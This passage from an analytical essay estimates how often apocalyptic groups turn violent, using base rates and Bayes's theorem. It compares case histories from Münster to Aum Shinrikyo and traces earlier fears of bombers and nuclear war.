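That would follow only if 15 percent of groups in the world were violent, as in their sample. If 24 groups in 2,000 are violent, as in Bromley's count, and the clustering works as well as it did in the thesis, the cluster would include all 24 violent groups and 7 in every 44 of the other 1,976, or about 314. Only 24 of the 338 groups in the cluster, about 7 percent, would be violent. Even that estimate is generous, because Taylor and Struve chose the 75 percent threshold after trying several and seeing where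 the violent groups fell.

Bromley doubts that a checklist of this kind can work. According to *Violence and new religions* (Cimino, 2002), he told a conference that violence is hard to predict from objective measures because it depends partly on whether a group feels under attack. A score assigned years later would easily miss that feeling.

### A worked example

Taylor and Struve's results suggest that violent groups are more apocalyptic than others. To estimate the chance that an apocalyptic group becomes violent, we also need to know how common apocalyptic groups are. Nobody has measured this, so the following example assumes a figure.

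Suppose 24 of 2,000 groups are violent and a third of all the groups are apocalyptic. Suppose also that all 24 violent groups are apocalyptic, which is the assumption most favorable to the critics. Then 24 of the 667 apocalyptic groups, or 3.6 percent, are violent, and the other 643 are peaceful.

The general rule is a form of Bayes's theorem:

rate among apocalyptic groups = overall rate × (share of violent groups that are apocalyptic ÷ share of all groups that are apocalyptic)

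Here that is 1.2 percent × (1 ÷ ⅓), or 3.6 percent.

The likelihood ratio measures how strongly apocalyptic belief indicates that a group is violent. It is the share of violent groups that are apocalyptic divided by the share of nonviolent groups that are. In the example, those shares are 100 percent and about 33 percent, so the ratio is roughly 3. Learning that a group is apocalyptic therefore roughly triples the odds that it is violent, but the odds remain low because they were very low to begin with.

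The assumed third has a large effect on the answer. The table keeps the other assumptions and changes only that one.

| Share of all groups that are apocalyptic | Number of apocalyptic groups | Share of these that are violent | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 100 | 24% | 26 |
| 10% | 200 | 12% | 11 |
| One third | 667 | 3.6% | 3.1 |
| Half | 1,000 | 2.4% | 2.0 |
| Two thirds | 1,333 | 1.8% | 1.5 |

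A writer can make apocalyptic belief look dangerous by defining it narrowly, or harmless by defining it broadly enough to include most of Christianity. But counting only groups that expect the end within a few years would probably exclude some of the 24 violent groups along with nonviolent ones, so the rate would rise less steeply than in the table.

The assumption that every violent group is apocalyptic is also too strong. According to Taylor and Struve, MOVE had no apocalyptic teachings, and their figures imply that one other violent group scored only 0 or 1 for such teachings. If we count groups that scored 2 or more as apocalyptic, six of their eight violent groups qualify. Their published averages and counts imply that between 4 and 18 of their 44 nonviolent groups do too. If the same proportions hold for Bromley's 24 violent groups in 2,000, about 2 to 9 percent of apocalyptic groups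 turn violent.

That range has all the faults of the thesis and the count it is based on, so it should not be taken as a measurement. Still, only a large error could put the true figure near 50 percent. By the same figures, apocalyptic belief is about two to eight times as common among violent groups as among peaceful ones. Bromley is therefore probably wrong that it has no predictive value, but a critic who takes it to mean that violence is likely is further from the truth.

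### Cases chosen because people died

Better figures are hard to get because most of the research covers groups chosen because they turned violent. Taylor and Struve took the traits in their thesis from that research, so they were bound to look for features that scholars had already noticed in Aum and at Jonestown.

Some scholars object to this. A speaker on the Religious Studies Project's panel accused colleagues of ignoring the counterexamples, and Bromley and Melton warn against using the extreme cases as templates for other groups.

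News coverage adds to the problem because, as Bromley notes, rumors of coming violence get wide publicity, but reporters seldom return to the story when nothing happens. He cites false rumors of a mass suicide by Chen Tao, a Taiwanese group in Texas. The Concerned Christians, a Colorado group that Israel expelled in 1999, set off a similar alarm.

The year 2000 came close to a proper test, because officials and scholars knew in advance when many groups expected something to happen. As the date approached, the Canadian Security Intelligence Service described heightened concern that some groups would act violently on their beliefs, though it noted that many others expected a peaceful change. Bromley lists one major episode from that year, the deaths of about 780 people in the Ugandan movement, and no general outbreak of the kind people had feared. We can't calculate a rate of violence from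 this, because nobody knows how many groups had attached importance to the date.

Studying peaceful groups alongside violent ones can reduce the bias. In a doctoral thesis, Francis (2011) compared three violent groups (Aum, al Qaeda and the Red Army Faction) with three nonviolent ones, including Agonshu, a Japanese religion to which Aum's founder had once belonged. He coded each group's public statements for the beliefs and values it treated as non-negotiable. Such a comparison can show which beliefs distinguish the violent groups, but not how often those beliefs lead to violence, because Francis chose how many groups of each kind to include.

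Newer datasets don't measure how often apocalyptic groups turn violent. *Countermovement Mobilization and State Raids on Minority Religious Communities* (Wright and Palmer, 2018) draws on an ongoing study of government raids in 19 Western-style democracies. The study could help to show whether raids provoke violence, but it counts what states did to groups, not what the groups did. Bitter Winter, an online magazine about religious freedom, summarizes a journal issue that found no evidence that new religious movements are more violent than traditional religions. That comparison doesn't separate apocalyptic believers from others, because both kinds of religion include them.

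The same summary mentions a case that an American count could easily miss. In 2006, Chinese courts sentenced three leaders of a movement called Three Grades of Servants to death for twenty homicides, mostly of members of a rival movement. Bitter Winter advises caution about Chinese verdicts, but if the killings happened as the courts said, they show that counting only famous massacres can understate how often apocalyptic groups turn violent.

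A sound study would list groups when they form, record their beliefs before any violence occurs, and follow them for decades, including those that dissolve. It would also include secular groups. All the counts above cover mainly religious movements, and they give no rate of violence for people who expect nuclear war or climate disaster because of scientists' warnings.

### Rare and very deadly

Violent groups differ enormously in how much harm they do, so a low rate of violence is less reassuring than it would be if each did about the same amount. Bromley's figures for the six major episodes between 1978 and 2000 add up to roughly 1,900 deaths, nearly nine in ten of them at Jonestown and in Uganda. In 1977, before Jonestown, the average harm per group would have looked far smaller. When a few cases account for almost all the deaths, a long quiet period is little help in predicting how bad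 the next case could be.

Most of the dead were members of the groups. Barker told the Religious Studies Project's panel that very few groups have killed strangers, naming Aum and the Manson family as exceptions. She added that this might change if such groups got hold of something like sarin, as Aum did. Access to weapons would then affect the expected death toll more than a group's beliefs, and even a small chance of a very large attack could mean more expected deaths than these groups have caused so far.

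There is therefore a good case for paying some attention to apocalyptic groups, even though 643 of the 667 groups in the worked example are peaceful. Most groups seem to withstand a good deal of hostility without turning violent. Bromley writes that members of new religions have often faced abductions, armed attacks and provocative police actions, and that in virtually all these cases the movements went to court instead of retaliating. But if heavy-handed policing stopped all 24 violent groups from killing anyone and drove just 4 percent of the peaceful ones to violence, there would be more violent groups than before.

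## Historical movements that sought salvation through destruction

We need case histories, rather than rates, to learn why a particular group destroyed itself or attacked others. Six movements fit the idea of seeking salvation through destruction better than most. They range from the Anabaptists of Münster in the 1530s to Aum Shinrikyo in the 1990s, and their death tolls run from 39 to tens of millions. For each, we ask what members expected, what they destroyed, what set off the destruction, and whether they feared a new technology.

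### Münster and the Taiping

The Anabaptists baptized adults instead of infants, and both Catholic and Lutheran rulers put them to death for it. In the early 1530s, many Anabaptists in the Netherlands and northwestern Germany expected Christ to return within a year or two. Jan Matthys, a baker from Haarlem, announced that God would soon destroy the wicked and that believers would be safe only in the city of Münster, the New Jerusalem. In February 1534, Anabaptists won control of the city council, and within days they drove out everyone who refused baptism. The prince-bishop who ruled the region besieged the city.

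Matthys had said the end would come by Easter. On Easter Sunday he led a handful of men out to fight the besiegers, who killed him. His successor, a young tailor named Jan van Leiden, introduced polygamy, took the title of king and executed people who defied him. His followers held their goods in common, smashed the art in the churches and burned books other than the Bible. By the spring of 1535 people in the city were starving, and in June the bishop's soldiers broke in and slaughtered the defenders. The total death toll is unknown, but it was at least several hundred.

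Cohn thought that hardship had made people in the region receptive to apocalyptic preaching. Plague struck in 1529, the harvest failed, and the price of rye almost tripled in a year. But expecting the end did not commit anyone to war. Melchior Hoffman, whose preaching gave Matthys much of his message, expected it just as soon but told believers to wait for it unarmed. Technology does not seem to have worried Münster's Anabaptists. They burned books because of their contents, but they published their own pamphlets on a printing press, which was still a fairly new invention.

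The Taiping rebellion in China was much larger. Its leader, Hong Xiuquan, failed the civil service examinations several times, and after one failure in 1837 he fell ill and had visions. Some years later, after reading a Christian tract, he concluded that he had met God in those visions, was the younger brother of Jesus, and had orders to rid the world of demons. He came to believe the Manchus, whose Qing dynasty ruled China, were among these demons. His first followers were mostly poor villagers in the southern province of Guangxi. They smashed temple idols, fought off government troops in the winter of 1850–51, and in 1853 captured Nanjing, where they massacred the Manchu residents. They made the city the capital of their Heavenly Kingdom of Great Peace and held it until 1864.

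Historians commonly put the deaths in the Taiping Rebellion at 20 to 30 million, most of them from famine and disease. Qing armies also massacred people and ruined farmland during the civil war, so we can't attribute all of the deaths to the rebels' beliefs. The rebellion also had many worldly causes. The followers of its leader, Hong Xiuquan, were fighting their neighbors over land. China's defeat by Britain in the Opium War of 1839–42 had humiliated the dynasty and shifted trade away from the south, where porters and boatmen lost their work.

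The Taiping leaders wanted to acquire foreign machines, though they had some reason to fear them, since British steamships had helped to win that war. In 1859 Hong's cousin and chief minister, Hong Rengan, proposed that the Heavenly Kingdom build railways and steamships.

### The Xhosa cattle-killing

The Xhosa of southern Africa are the clearest example of people destroying their own food supply because they thought salvation depended on it. Most of them killed no one, but they slaughtered their cattle, threw away their grain and stopped planting.

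Before the cattle-killing, the Xhosa had already lost land, cattle and crops to colonial conquest. *'Soft' Believers and 'Hard' Unbelievers in the Xhosa Cattle-Killing* (Peires, 1986) describes a kingdom of perhaps 70,000 people in 1800 that lost large tracts of land to the Cape Colony in wars over the following decades. In 1847, Britain annexed about half of their remaining land. When the Xhosa in the annexed territory revolted in 1850, British troops burned their crops and seized their cattle. By the end of the war in 1853, many families had no cattle or seed corn left, and some people went to work on settlers' farms. A new governor, Sir George Grey, arrived in late 1854 and began placing British magistrates over the chiefs.

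Then the cattle began to die of lungsickness, a contagious disease that slowly suffocates them. It had reached the Cape in 1853 aboard a ship carrying Friesian bulls. Infected animals could look healthy for many months, so quarantines did not work. One chief, Phatho, lost 2,400 of his 2,500 cattle. The Xhosa tended to attribute disasters on this scale to sorcery or to their own wrongdoing, which they also called witchcraft.

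By October 1855 at least five prophets were telling the Xhosa to kill their cattle and stop cultivating. News of the Crimean War had reached the Xhosa, and some prophets said that the Russians were dead Xhosa warriors who had beaten the British and were coming to free their people. In April 1856 a girl of about sixteen named Nongqawuse reported that she had met two strangers by a river, who gave the names of men long dead. Peires (1987), in *The Central Beliefs of the Xhosa Cattle-Killing*, translates a Xhosa account of what they told her. The strangers said that people who practised witchcraft had reared the cattle with defiled hands, so every animal had to die. The Xhosa should dig new grain pits, build new houses and cattle-folds, and sew new milk sacks, because the whole nation would rise from the dead. Believers also expected healthy new cattle, and Peires argues that beyond the resurrection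 they expected a repetition of the original Creation that would make the earth new.

Nongqawuse's uncle, Mhlakaza, spread her message, and she took visitors to the river to see the "new people" as dark shapes in the water. Some left convinced she was a fraud, but the Xhosa king, Sarhili, believed her and ordered his people to obey.

Over thirteen months the Xhosa killed about 400,000 cattle. Some 40,000 people starved to death, and at least as many left home in search of food. The government gave almost all the remaining Xhosa land to white settlers and its black allies, and nearly eighty years of resistance to the colony ended. Peires estimates that 85 percent of Xhosa men took part. He based this on how far the male population of the seven worst-affected chiefdoms fell during 1857, so the figure is an estimate of how many men had died or left, but nobody seriously doubts that most people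 believed the prophecy.

Nongqawuse first predicted that the dead would rise in mid-August 1856. They did not, nor did they in November, January or February. As we saw earlier, a failed prophecy usually ends a group, but this one survived because she had said the dead would rise only when the last of the old cattle had died, and a minority refused to kill theirs. After each failure, she and Mhlakaza blamed these unbelievers. Believers then attacked the unbelievers' herds and gardens, at times bringing the country close to civil war, and the cattle-killing continued until May 1857.

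### Why the Xhosa killed their cattle

Grey claimed the chiefs had plotted to make their people hungry enough to fight. Many Xhosa have since blamed a plot by Grey instead. In *The Late Great Plot*, Peires rejects the theory about the chiefs and thinks we can learn more from it about Grey's methods than about the Xhosa.

In his 1986 article, Peires tested other explanations by comparing the chiefs who killed their cattle with those who refused. Loss of land explains the difference poorly, because Sarhili, Mhala and Phatho lost none in the war of 1850–53 yet led the movement, while the Ngqika Xhosa, who lost the most, were slow to join. Disease explains it better. Lungsickness never reached the mountain herds of the chief Anta, whose chiefdom was the only one that took no part. Another chief, Feni, opposed the killing for almost a year but began to slaughter in April 1857, after the main prophecy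 had failed, when the disease broke out among his own cattle. But the Mfengu, African allies of the colony, reported losing 90 percent of their cattle or more, and nearly all of them refused to kill the rest. Peires therefore calls lungsickness a necessary cause but not a sufficient one.

He thinks the best clue is in the names the Xhosa gave to the two sides. They called the believers "soft", meaning willing to put the community before oneself, and the unbelievers "hard". Many unbelievers were wealthy men who had begun to sell meat and corn that custom expected them to share. In this reading, the believers were mostly poorer people defending a way of life based on mutual help, and Nongqawuse offered them a last chance to keep it.

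Other historians dispute nearly every part of this account. Christian Andreas, who studied the epidemic, argues that the colonial figures for cattle deaths are unreliable, that some households lost almost nothing, and that the disease had been spreading for more than a year before the killing began. But prophets in the infected districts were already calling for slaughter in 1855, so the delay does less to weaken the link between the disease and the killing than it seems to. Helen Bradford objects that male historians have treated Nongqawuse as her uncle's puppet. The uncle's identity is also uncertain. Peires thought he had once been Wilhelm Goliat, an archdeacon's servant, which would help explain the Christian elements in the prophecy, but Davies (2007), in *Raising the dead*, calls this identification a "delusion".

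The historian JJ Klaas, interviewed in eNCA's *Colonial narratives*, argues that people killed their cattle to stop lungsickness and not just because of a prophecy. He has a point, because some owners were already slaughtering healthy animals before they could catch the disease. One reason was that it was illegal to sell the hide of an animal that had died of it. But disease control can't explain why people also threw away their corn and refused to sow, so the prophecy is still needed to explain what they did.

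*The Xhosa Cattle-Killing Movement in History and Literature* (2009) notes that explanations of the movement have changed along with South African history, which is a reason to be cautious about the current favorite. Many writers now emphasize the damage done by colonial rule. *Disease and dispossession the catalyst behind great cattle killing* (2026), a column in the South African newspaper Daily Dispatch, describes lungsickness as the last blow to a society that war and the loss of land had already weakened. This seems right but incomplete, because lungsickness and colonial conquest both spread across much of Africa without causing anything similar elsewhere.

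The Xhosa prophets did not tell anyone to destroy guns or ploughs, and nobody thought that machines would end the world, even though the Xhosa had good reason to hate European technology after British weapons had killed thousands of their young men. The closest thing to a quarrel over technology is that some leading unbelievers bought ploughs and wagons, but the believers condemned them for selfishness.

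### The Solar Temple and Heaven's Gate

Two small groups of the 1990s expected salvation somewhere other than on earth, and most of the people they killed were their own members.

Joseph Di Mambro, a jeweler, and Luc Jouret, a doctor who practised homeopathy, led the Solar Temple. Bromley writes that Jouret attracted well-educated and prosperous audiences in Europe, the Caribbean and Canada with a mix of alternative medicine, New Age spirituality and predictions of environmental disaster. The group set up a commune in Quebec partly because its leaders thought the province would be relatively safe. By 1989 it had about five hundred members.

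In the early 1990s the leaders of the Order of the Solar Temple quarreled, recruitment collapsed, and police arrested two members for buying illegal weapons. A technician named Tony Dutoit, who had helped the leader Joseph Di Mambro fake the appearances of spiritual "Masters" in the group's ritual chambers, told other members about the trick. In the autumn of 1994 members murdered Dutoit, his wife and their baby in Quebec. Within days 48 people were dead in Switzerland, many of whom had not chosen to die. By 1997 about 75 people had died.

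Fear of environmental disaster is partly a fear of technology, since people who expect such a disaster usually blame industry. But for the Order of the Solar Temple, this fear was a reason to move to Quebec, where members hoped to survive. The leaders turned to murder and suicide after the group was in trouble, and their exposure as frauds probably mattered more than pollution.

Marshall Applewhite and Bonnie Nettles, the founders of Heaven's Gate, taught from the 1970s that a spacecraft would carry their followers to a "Level Above Human". The group at first expected to board it alive. After Nettles died of cancer in 1985, Applewhite began to teach that believers could leave their bodies behind. In March 1997 he and 38 followers killed themselves in a rented mansion near San Diego. They believed that a spacecraft was travelling with the comet Hale–Bopp and that the earth was about to be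 "recycled". At least two others later killed themselves to join them.

The members of Heaven's Gate earned their living by designing websites and explained their departure on one of their own, so they did not oppose technology. They were not under siege either, and Bromley attributes their deaths mainly to developments within the group. He attributes the Solar Temple deaths to a mixture of internal and external causes.

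### Aum Shinrikyo

Aum Shinrikyo is the strongest example for critics of apocalyptic warnings. Its leader predicted a nuclear war, which was a realistic fear about an existing technology. He recruited scientists, who built weapons and used them on strangers.

Shoko Asahara, born Chizuo Matsumoto, grew up poor and nearly blind. He failed the entrance examination for Tokyo University, and in 1982 he lost his license to sell herbal medicine for selling bogus remedies. He founded a yoga and meditation group in 1984 with fifteen followers, and claimed that he could levitate and foresee the future. By 1995 his movement, Aum, had about 10,000 members in Japan and 30,000 in Russia. Some 1,200 of the Japanese members were renunciants, who gave Aum everything they owned, cut off their families and lived in its communes.

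According to Wessinger, Asahara told a seminar in May 1987 that nuclear war was sure to break out between 1999 and 2003, but that people could prevent it by spreading Aum's training around the world. He later said that disaster would be averted if 30,000 people became renunciants. So he began with an ordinary warning about a disaster that people could act to prevent. Within a few years he had gone from dreading the end to longing for it, which suggests that there is no firm line between the two attitudes.

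Wessinger traces the apocalyptic predictions of Aum Shinrikyo's leader, Shoko Asahara, to the Book of Revelation, his own supposed psychic powers and Nostradamus, the sixteenth-century astrologer whose prophecy of a "King of Terror" in July 1999 had been popular in Japan since 1973. He did not get them from scientists who studied nuclear weapons. Animated films also shaped his followers' imaginations. Many were about heroes with superhuman powers who saved a ruined world, and Aum named its air purifiers "Cosmos Cleaners" after a machine in one film that removed radioactivity from the earth. But these stories would have been much less frightening if nuclear weapons had not existed.

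### The scientists

About three-quarters of Aum's Japanese members were in their twenties and thirties, and many of its leaders had scientific training. Hideo Murai, who ran its science program, had studied physics and done research at a steel company. Its chief chemist, Masami Tsuchiya, had a master's degree in organic chemistry and reportedly joined because Aum had better laboratories than his university. The five men who released nerve gas in the Tokyo subway included a heart surgeon, an electronics engineer and a former graduate student in particle physics.

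In Wessinger's account, many of these recruits joined because they found ordinary careers in Japan unrewarding and wanted mystical experiences, and Asahara promised them superhuman powers. Nuclear war has little to do with this explanation. Asahara also did not ask members to give up technology. They rented caps fitted with electrodes that were supposed to match their brain waves to his, for about a million yen a month. Members also built several laboratories, which we would not expect if fear of technology had driven Aum.

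Asahara's prophecy of nuclear war could still keep members who had joined for other reasons from leaving. He taught that only spiritually advanced people would survive the war, which made leaving seem dangerous. As recruitment faltered, he moved the predicted date earlier, first to 1997 and then to 1995. Wessinger thinks he did this partly to attract members and strengthen their commitment. But he also claimed that he could not be wrong, and each earlier date left less time before events could disprove that claim.

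### From surviving Armageddon to causing it

The order of events matters because scholars disagree about what came first. The main steps were these:

- **1987:** Asahara predicts a nuclear war that Aum can still prevent.
- **Autumn 1988:** He has reluctant members beaten. One member, Terayuki Majima, dies during harsh ascetic training, and the leaders hide his death.
- **February 1989:** Shuji Taguchi, who knows about the death, wants to leave. Members murder him on Asahara's orders.
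- **1989:** Asahara publishes two books on the Book of Revelation. In November members murder Tsutsumi Sakamoto, a lawyer for the families of Aum members, together with his wife and baby son.
- **1990:** Asahara and 24 followers run for parliament and lose badly. He receives 1,783 votes. Aum begins building shelters and developing weapons.
- **June 1994:** Members release nerve gas in the town of Matsumoto, where three judges are about to decide a lawsuit against Aum. Seven people die.
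- **March 1995:** Members release nerve gas in the Tokyo subway, killing about a dozen people and injuring more than 5,000.

After the election, Asahara told about a thousand followers that Aum would no longer try to save everybody, only its own members, who would inherit the earth after Armageddon. In 1992 he told university audiences that nuclear, biological and chemical weapons would kill 90 percent of humanity.

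The police concluded that Aum members had killed 31 people between October 1988 and March 1995. Bromley counts the subway passengers separately, which would bring the total to about 43. Many of the dead were members, including some who had tried to leave.

### Doctrine, internal crisis or outside pressure

Lifton and others emphasize doctrine, and there is good evidence for their view. Wessinger writes that by 1990 Asahara had ordered his scientists to develop weapons of mass destruction to make his prophecies come true. Ikuo Hayashi, a surgeon who took part in the subway attack, testified that the attackers thought they were serving the world. Asahara also taught a doctrine of *poa*, by which a guru who ordered a killing saved the victim from accumulating more bad karma, so killers who believed it could think they were helping their victims.

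But Asahara seems to have adapted the doctrine of *poa* to justify murders he wanted for other reasons. The World Religions and Spirituality Project's *Aum Shinrikyō Timeline* describes *poa* in 1988 as a ritual for helping a dead person's spirit. Asahara applied the term to Taguchi's murder the following year. Taguchi had threatened to expose Aum, which gave Asahara a practical motive for killing him. Lifton himself called the doctrine a "convenient rationalization".

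Ian Reader, who studies Japanese religion, stresses that Aum's leaders had hidden a death and then a murder before they met serious opposition, so any investigation could ruin them. This explains why they reacted so violently to Sakamoto. He was also about to disprove a claim that Kyoto University had found unique DNA in Asahara's blood, which Aum was selling to its members. The group was also far short of its target for renunciants.

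*Violence and New Religious Movements* puts more weight on outside pressure, or at least on how Aum's leaders perceived it. Aum faced real hostility from a magazine that ran a seven-part series demanding that it return people's children, villagers who tried to block buses carrying its members, and a press that mocked its election campaign. In response to Wessinger, who considers this "hardly extreme", the article argues that what mattered was how it felt to Asahara.

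That reply is hard to test, because the main evidence that Asahara felt unbearable pressure is that he resorted to violence. Asahara also invented much of the persecution. Aum told its members that American aircraft were dropping poison gas on its communes, apparently to explain leaks from its own laboratories. Leaders who knew where the gas came from could hardly have felt persecuted by it, though ordinary members may well have.

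Wessinger quotes a prediction of nuclear war that Asahara made in 1987, more than a year before the first known death. This contradicts the article's claim that he started announcing prophecies in 1991, which would have been too late to cause the first murders.

The evidence suggests that Aum's violence had different causes at different stages. Brutal training and the need to hide its results explain the first killings better than the prophecy does. The prophecy matters more to what came next, because a wish to hide a death can explain why Aum's leaders murdered a lawyer, but not why they wanted weapons that could kill a large part of a city. The immediate reason for the subway attack, however, was practical. Aum wanted to head off a police raid, and the trains it attacked were converging on a station near police headquarters.

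The police might have stopped Aum much earlier. In 1989, after the Sakamotos disappeared, an Aum badge turned up in their home, but the group said its enemies had planted it, and the murderers remained free for almost six years. Wessinger counts the lack of monitoring among the causes of the violence.

Aum supports part of the critics' claim. Fear of nuclear weapons made Asahara's predicted catastrophe believable, and he used that prediction to control his followers and perhaps to justify mass murder. But many other people feared nuclear war in the 1980s. Asahara's followers also believed that one man knew the date, could not be mistaken, and had the right to decide who should die.

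### Comparing the six cases

| Movement | What members expected | What they destroyed | Deaths | What set it off | Fear of a new technology |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Münster | Christ's return and a New Jerusalem | Church art, books, opponents | Unknown, at least hundreds | Seizure of the city, then a siege | None |
| Taiping | A Heavenly Kingdom free of demons | Temples, Manchus, the Qing state | 20–30 million on all sides | Poverty, land disputes, clashes with troops | None |
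| Xhosa | The return of the dead, healthy cattle, a renewed earth | Their own cattle and grain | About 40,000 | Cattle disease after conquest | None |
| Solar Temple | A "transit" to another world | Themselves and people they called traitors | About 75 | Defections, quarrels, police attention | Partial: environmental disaster |
| Heaven's Gate | Rescue by spacecraft | Themselves | 39, and at least 2 later | A comet, after a founder's death changed the doctrine | None |
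| Aum Shinrikyo | Nuclear war, then a Buddhist kingdom | Defectors, critics, strangers | 31 to about 43 | Hidden killings, failure to grow, a coming police raid | Yes: nuclear weapons |

Fear of technology is clearly present in one case and partly present in another, both from the 1990s. This is weaker evidence against the critics than it seems, because nobody was warning the people of Münster or the Xhosa that a machine might end the world. The older cases show that such movements can arise without alarm about technology, but they can't show what that alarm does when it exists. Only the three cases from the 1990s bear on that question, and the third shows no fear of technology.

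Conquest, disease and poverty explain the older movements much better than those of the 1990s. Without lungsickness there would probably have been no Xhosa cattle-killing, and without the wars against the British, far fewer people might have been ready to believe in it. But the Solar Temple attracted prosperous professionals, and Aum Shinrikyo's scientists had good degrees and could have had good careers. Cohn's theory that uprooted and insecure people follow violent prophets therefore fits about half of these cases.

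Leadership fits the six movements better than either. In five of them, one or two people claimed special access to the divine or to a higher world, and their followers let them decide matters of life and death. The Xhosa are a partial exception. Sarhili's support was crucial, but Peires found that many commoners abandoned chiefs who opposed the killing, so the movement did not depend on obedience alone. As Robbins pointed out, however, many peaceful groups also have such leaders.

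Jayne Docherty's foreword to Wessinger's book offers a useful comparison. The Plains Indians of North America had also suffered conquest and lost the herds they depended on. Many took up the Ghost Dance, which they expected to bring back the buffalo and make white people disappear. The Xhosa had hoped for something very similar. But the Plains Indians' prophet asked them to dance, and the best-known killing connected with the movement was by US troops, at Wounded Knee in 1890. If the comparison is fair, conquest helps explain why people long for a new world, and their prophet's instructions help explain whether they destroy anything to get it. A public warning about a technology can create fear, but it rarely comes with instructions to destroy anything.

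We should be careful with this evidence because we know the movements mostly through other people. The Anabaptists' enemies wrote much of the history of Münster, and colonial officials wrote most of the documents on the Xhosa. Many details about Aum come from defendants who faced the death penalty and had good reason to blame Asahara.

The choice of cases also affects the result. We chose all six because they ended in destruction, so they can't show how often such beliefs lead to it. Choosing different destructive groups would also change the picture. The Peoples Temple, for example, is not in the table. Its leader, Jim Jones, predicted a nuclear disaster in the 1960s, took his family to Brazil to escape it, and later moved about 80 followers to a California valley. Replacing Heaven's Gate with the Peoples Temple would mean that nuclear fear appears in two of the three modern cases instead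 of one.

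## What followed earlier forecasts of technological catastrophe

We can start with the fears and look at what the people who held them did, so that we don't select cases because they were violent. Over the past century, many people expected bombers, nuclear weapons or faulty computers to end civilization. Most of those who acted on these fears signed petitions, marched or stored food.

### How long a technological fear lasts

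In *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse* (Palladium, 2026), Ben Landau-Taylor, who writes about society and industry, lists the main apocalyptic fears. He finds no popular ones during the Industrial Revolution. In the 1860s some intellectuals worried that coal would run out and industrial civilization would collapse, but the public took almost no notice. The first popular fear appeared right after the First World War, when writers throughout the West began to say that another war, fought with ever more powerful weapons, would destroy civilization. Popular fears about nuclear weapons, overpopulation, pollution, global warming and AI followed.

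He also proposes a rule, that the public will wait two or three decades for a predicted apocalypse. If it hasn't come by then, the fear fades, even though nobody has refuted the argument. We can check the rule against the dates in his own essay. The last column gives his explanation for each decline.

| Fear | Became popular | Lost its hold | Length | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| War with ever stronger weapons | 1918 | 1945 | 27 years | A world war, then the atomic bomb |
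| Worldwide radiation | 1950 | A decade or two later | 10–20 years | Attention moved elsewhere |
| All nuclear fears together | 1945 | Early 1990s | About 45 years | The Cold War ended |
| Pollution and scarcity | About 1970 | Late 1980s | Under 20 years | Regulation and cleaner technology |
| Global warming | Late 1980s | About 2024 | Over 35 years | People tired of waiting |
| AI | 2022 | Too early to say | – | – |

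Only the first fear clearly lasted between twenty and thirty years. Nuclear fear fits the rule only if we split it into a fear of radiation and a later fear of nuclear winter, in which smoke from burning cities would block the sun and ruin harvests. A rule is hard to disprove if we can choose where one fear ends and the next begins. Landau-Taylor gives no survey evidence that people have stopped worrying about the climate. Boredom also explains less than he suggests, since by his own account several fears declined because of events such as a war, the end of a war or a law against pollution.

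Even if the rule were right, it would offer little protection against violence. Aum Shinrikyo went from its first prophecy of nuclear war to nerve gas in seven years. More usefully, he describes how believers may become anxious, give money to activists, decide not to have children or stop saving for retirement. He names no violent movement that grew out of these fears, though he was not looking for one.

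He mentions several fears that never became popular, including one that a particle accelerator might destroy the planet. A count of violent groups would not include the death of a sixteen-year-old girl in central India, who killed herself when physicists at CERN started their new particle accelerator in September 2008. Her father told reporters that television programs about the end of the world had upset her.

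### Fear of the bomber

On November 10, 1932, Stanley Baldwin, a former British prime minister, told the House of Commons that "the bomber will always get through". He thought any town within reach of an airfield might be attacked in the first five minutes of a war. The idea had become popular ten years earlier, when P.R.C. Groves, a retired air officer, described the next war in a series of articles for *The Times*. Holman (2009), in *World police for world peace*, calls it the theory of the "knock-out blow", in which fleets of bombers would ignore the enemy's army and attack cities with explosives, fire and poison gas. Britain might collapse within days or weeks, and civilian casualties might run into the millions.

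*The Next War in the Air* (Holman, 2009) found that pacifists and militarists both came to believe that bombing would burn cities and kill huge numbers of people. They were right that cities would burn, but they greatly overestimated the number of deaths. British officials calculated in 1937 that two months of bombing could kill 600,000 people. German bombs and missiles killed about 60,000 civilians in Britain during all of the Second World War.

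The fear helped to produce one of the largest peace campaigns in history. The Women's International League for Peace and Freedom started a petition for world disarmament in May 1930. According to LSE, campaigners had gathered eight million signatures by February 1932, when a disarmament conference opened in Geneva with delegates from sixty countries. *Public Opinion*, a newspaper report from that week, describes Lord Cecil, a Conservative who had helped to create the League of Nations, asking the delegates to abolish bombing aircraft and put aviation under the League. But France and Germany could not agree, as Arming All Sides' *Feminists take on the world* recounts, and Germany walked out in October 1933.

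Some campaigners wanted to disarm every nation and give the aircraft to an international police force. Philip Noel Baker, an expert on disarmament, published the best-known plan in 1934. He proposed a force of a thousand fighter planes and no bombers, with crews from all over Europe. The planes would be based in small countries such as Sweden so that no great power could seize them. He put the cost at £20 million a year, about a fifth of what European countries were spending on their air forces. L.E.O. Charlton, a former air commodore, wanted three thousand aircraft and was willing to bomb an aggressor's ports and dams.

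The plan had critics on the left as well as the right. Helena Swanwick, a pacifist, thought the threat of punishment from the air might encourage a government to attack before the League could rule against it. H.N. Brailsford, a socialist journalist, feared that the existing League would use such a force to create "a stifling international despotism". These fears were never tested, because by 1937 it was clear that Germany and Italy would not join.

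No violent movement came out of this fear, but in the first week of the war, in September 1939, Londoners had some 400,000 cats and dogs put down, according to the historian Hilda Kean. The Independent gives a total of at least 750,000 pets and attributes the killing to fear of air raids and shortages. A government-backed committee had advised owners who were staying at home against it. Juliet Gardiner points out in a review of Kean's book that owners had various reasons, and that some knew how much their pets hated the noise of fireworks.

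The most serious harm may have come through governments. If nothing can stop bombers, governments have a reason to abolish them, but also a reason to own more than the enemy does. Baldwin made the second argument in the same speech, telling the Commons that the only defense was to kill the enemy's women and children faster than the enemy killed Britain's. After the Munich agreement in 1938, Charlton gave up on an international force for the time being and called for faster rearmament. Holman writes that by 1941, people who had learned to dread the bomber were coming to see it as their best hope of victory.

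British and American bombers killed several hundred thousand German civilians. We can't blame this only on the earlier warnings, since Britain had few other ways to attack Germany after the fall of France. But the apocalyptic forecasts came from the theory that bombing could win a war quickly, and that theory had also helped to make the case for a bomber force.

### Marches, shelters and prophecy after 1945

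Some of the most frightening forecasts of the nuclear age came from officials. In January 1959, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine, New York State's head of civil defense predicted that within five years most Americans would be living in fallout shelters and would see the sun only by taking a "calculated risk". In July 1961 President Kennedy urged families to prepare. The next day, American Heritage reports, he asked Congress for $10 million for a home alarm system that plugged into a wall socket.

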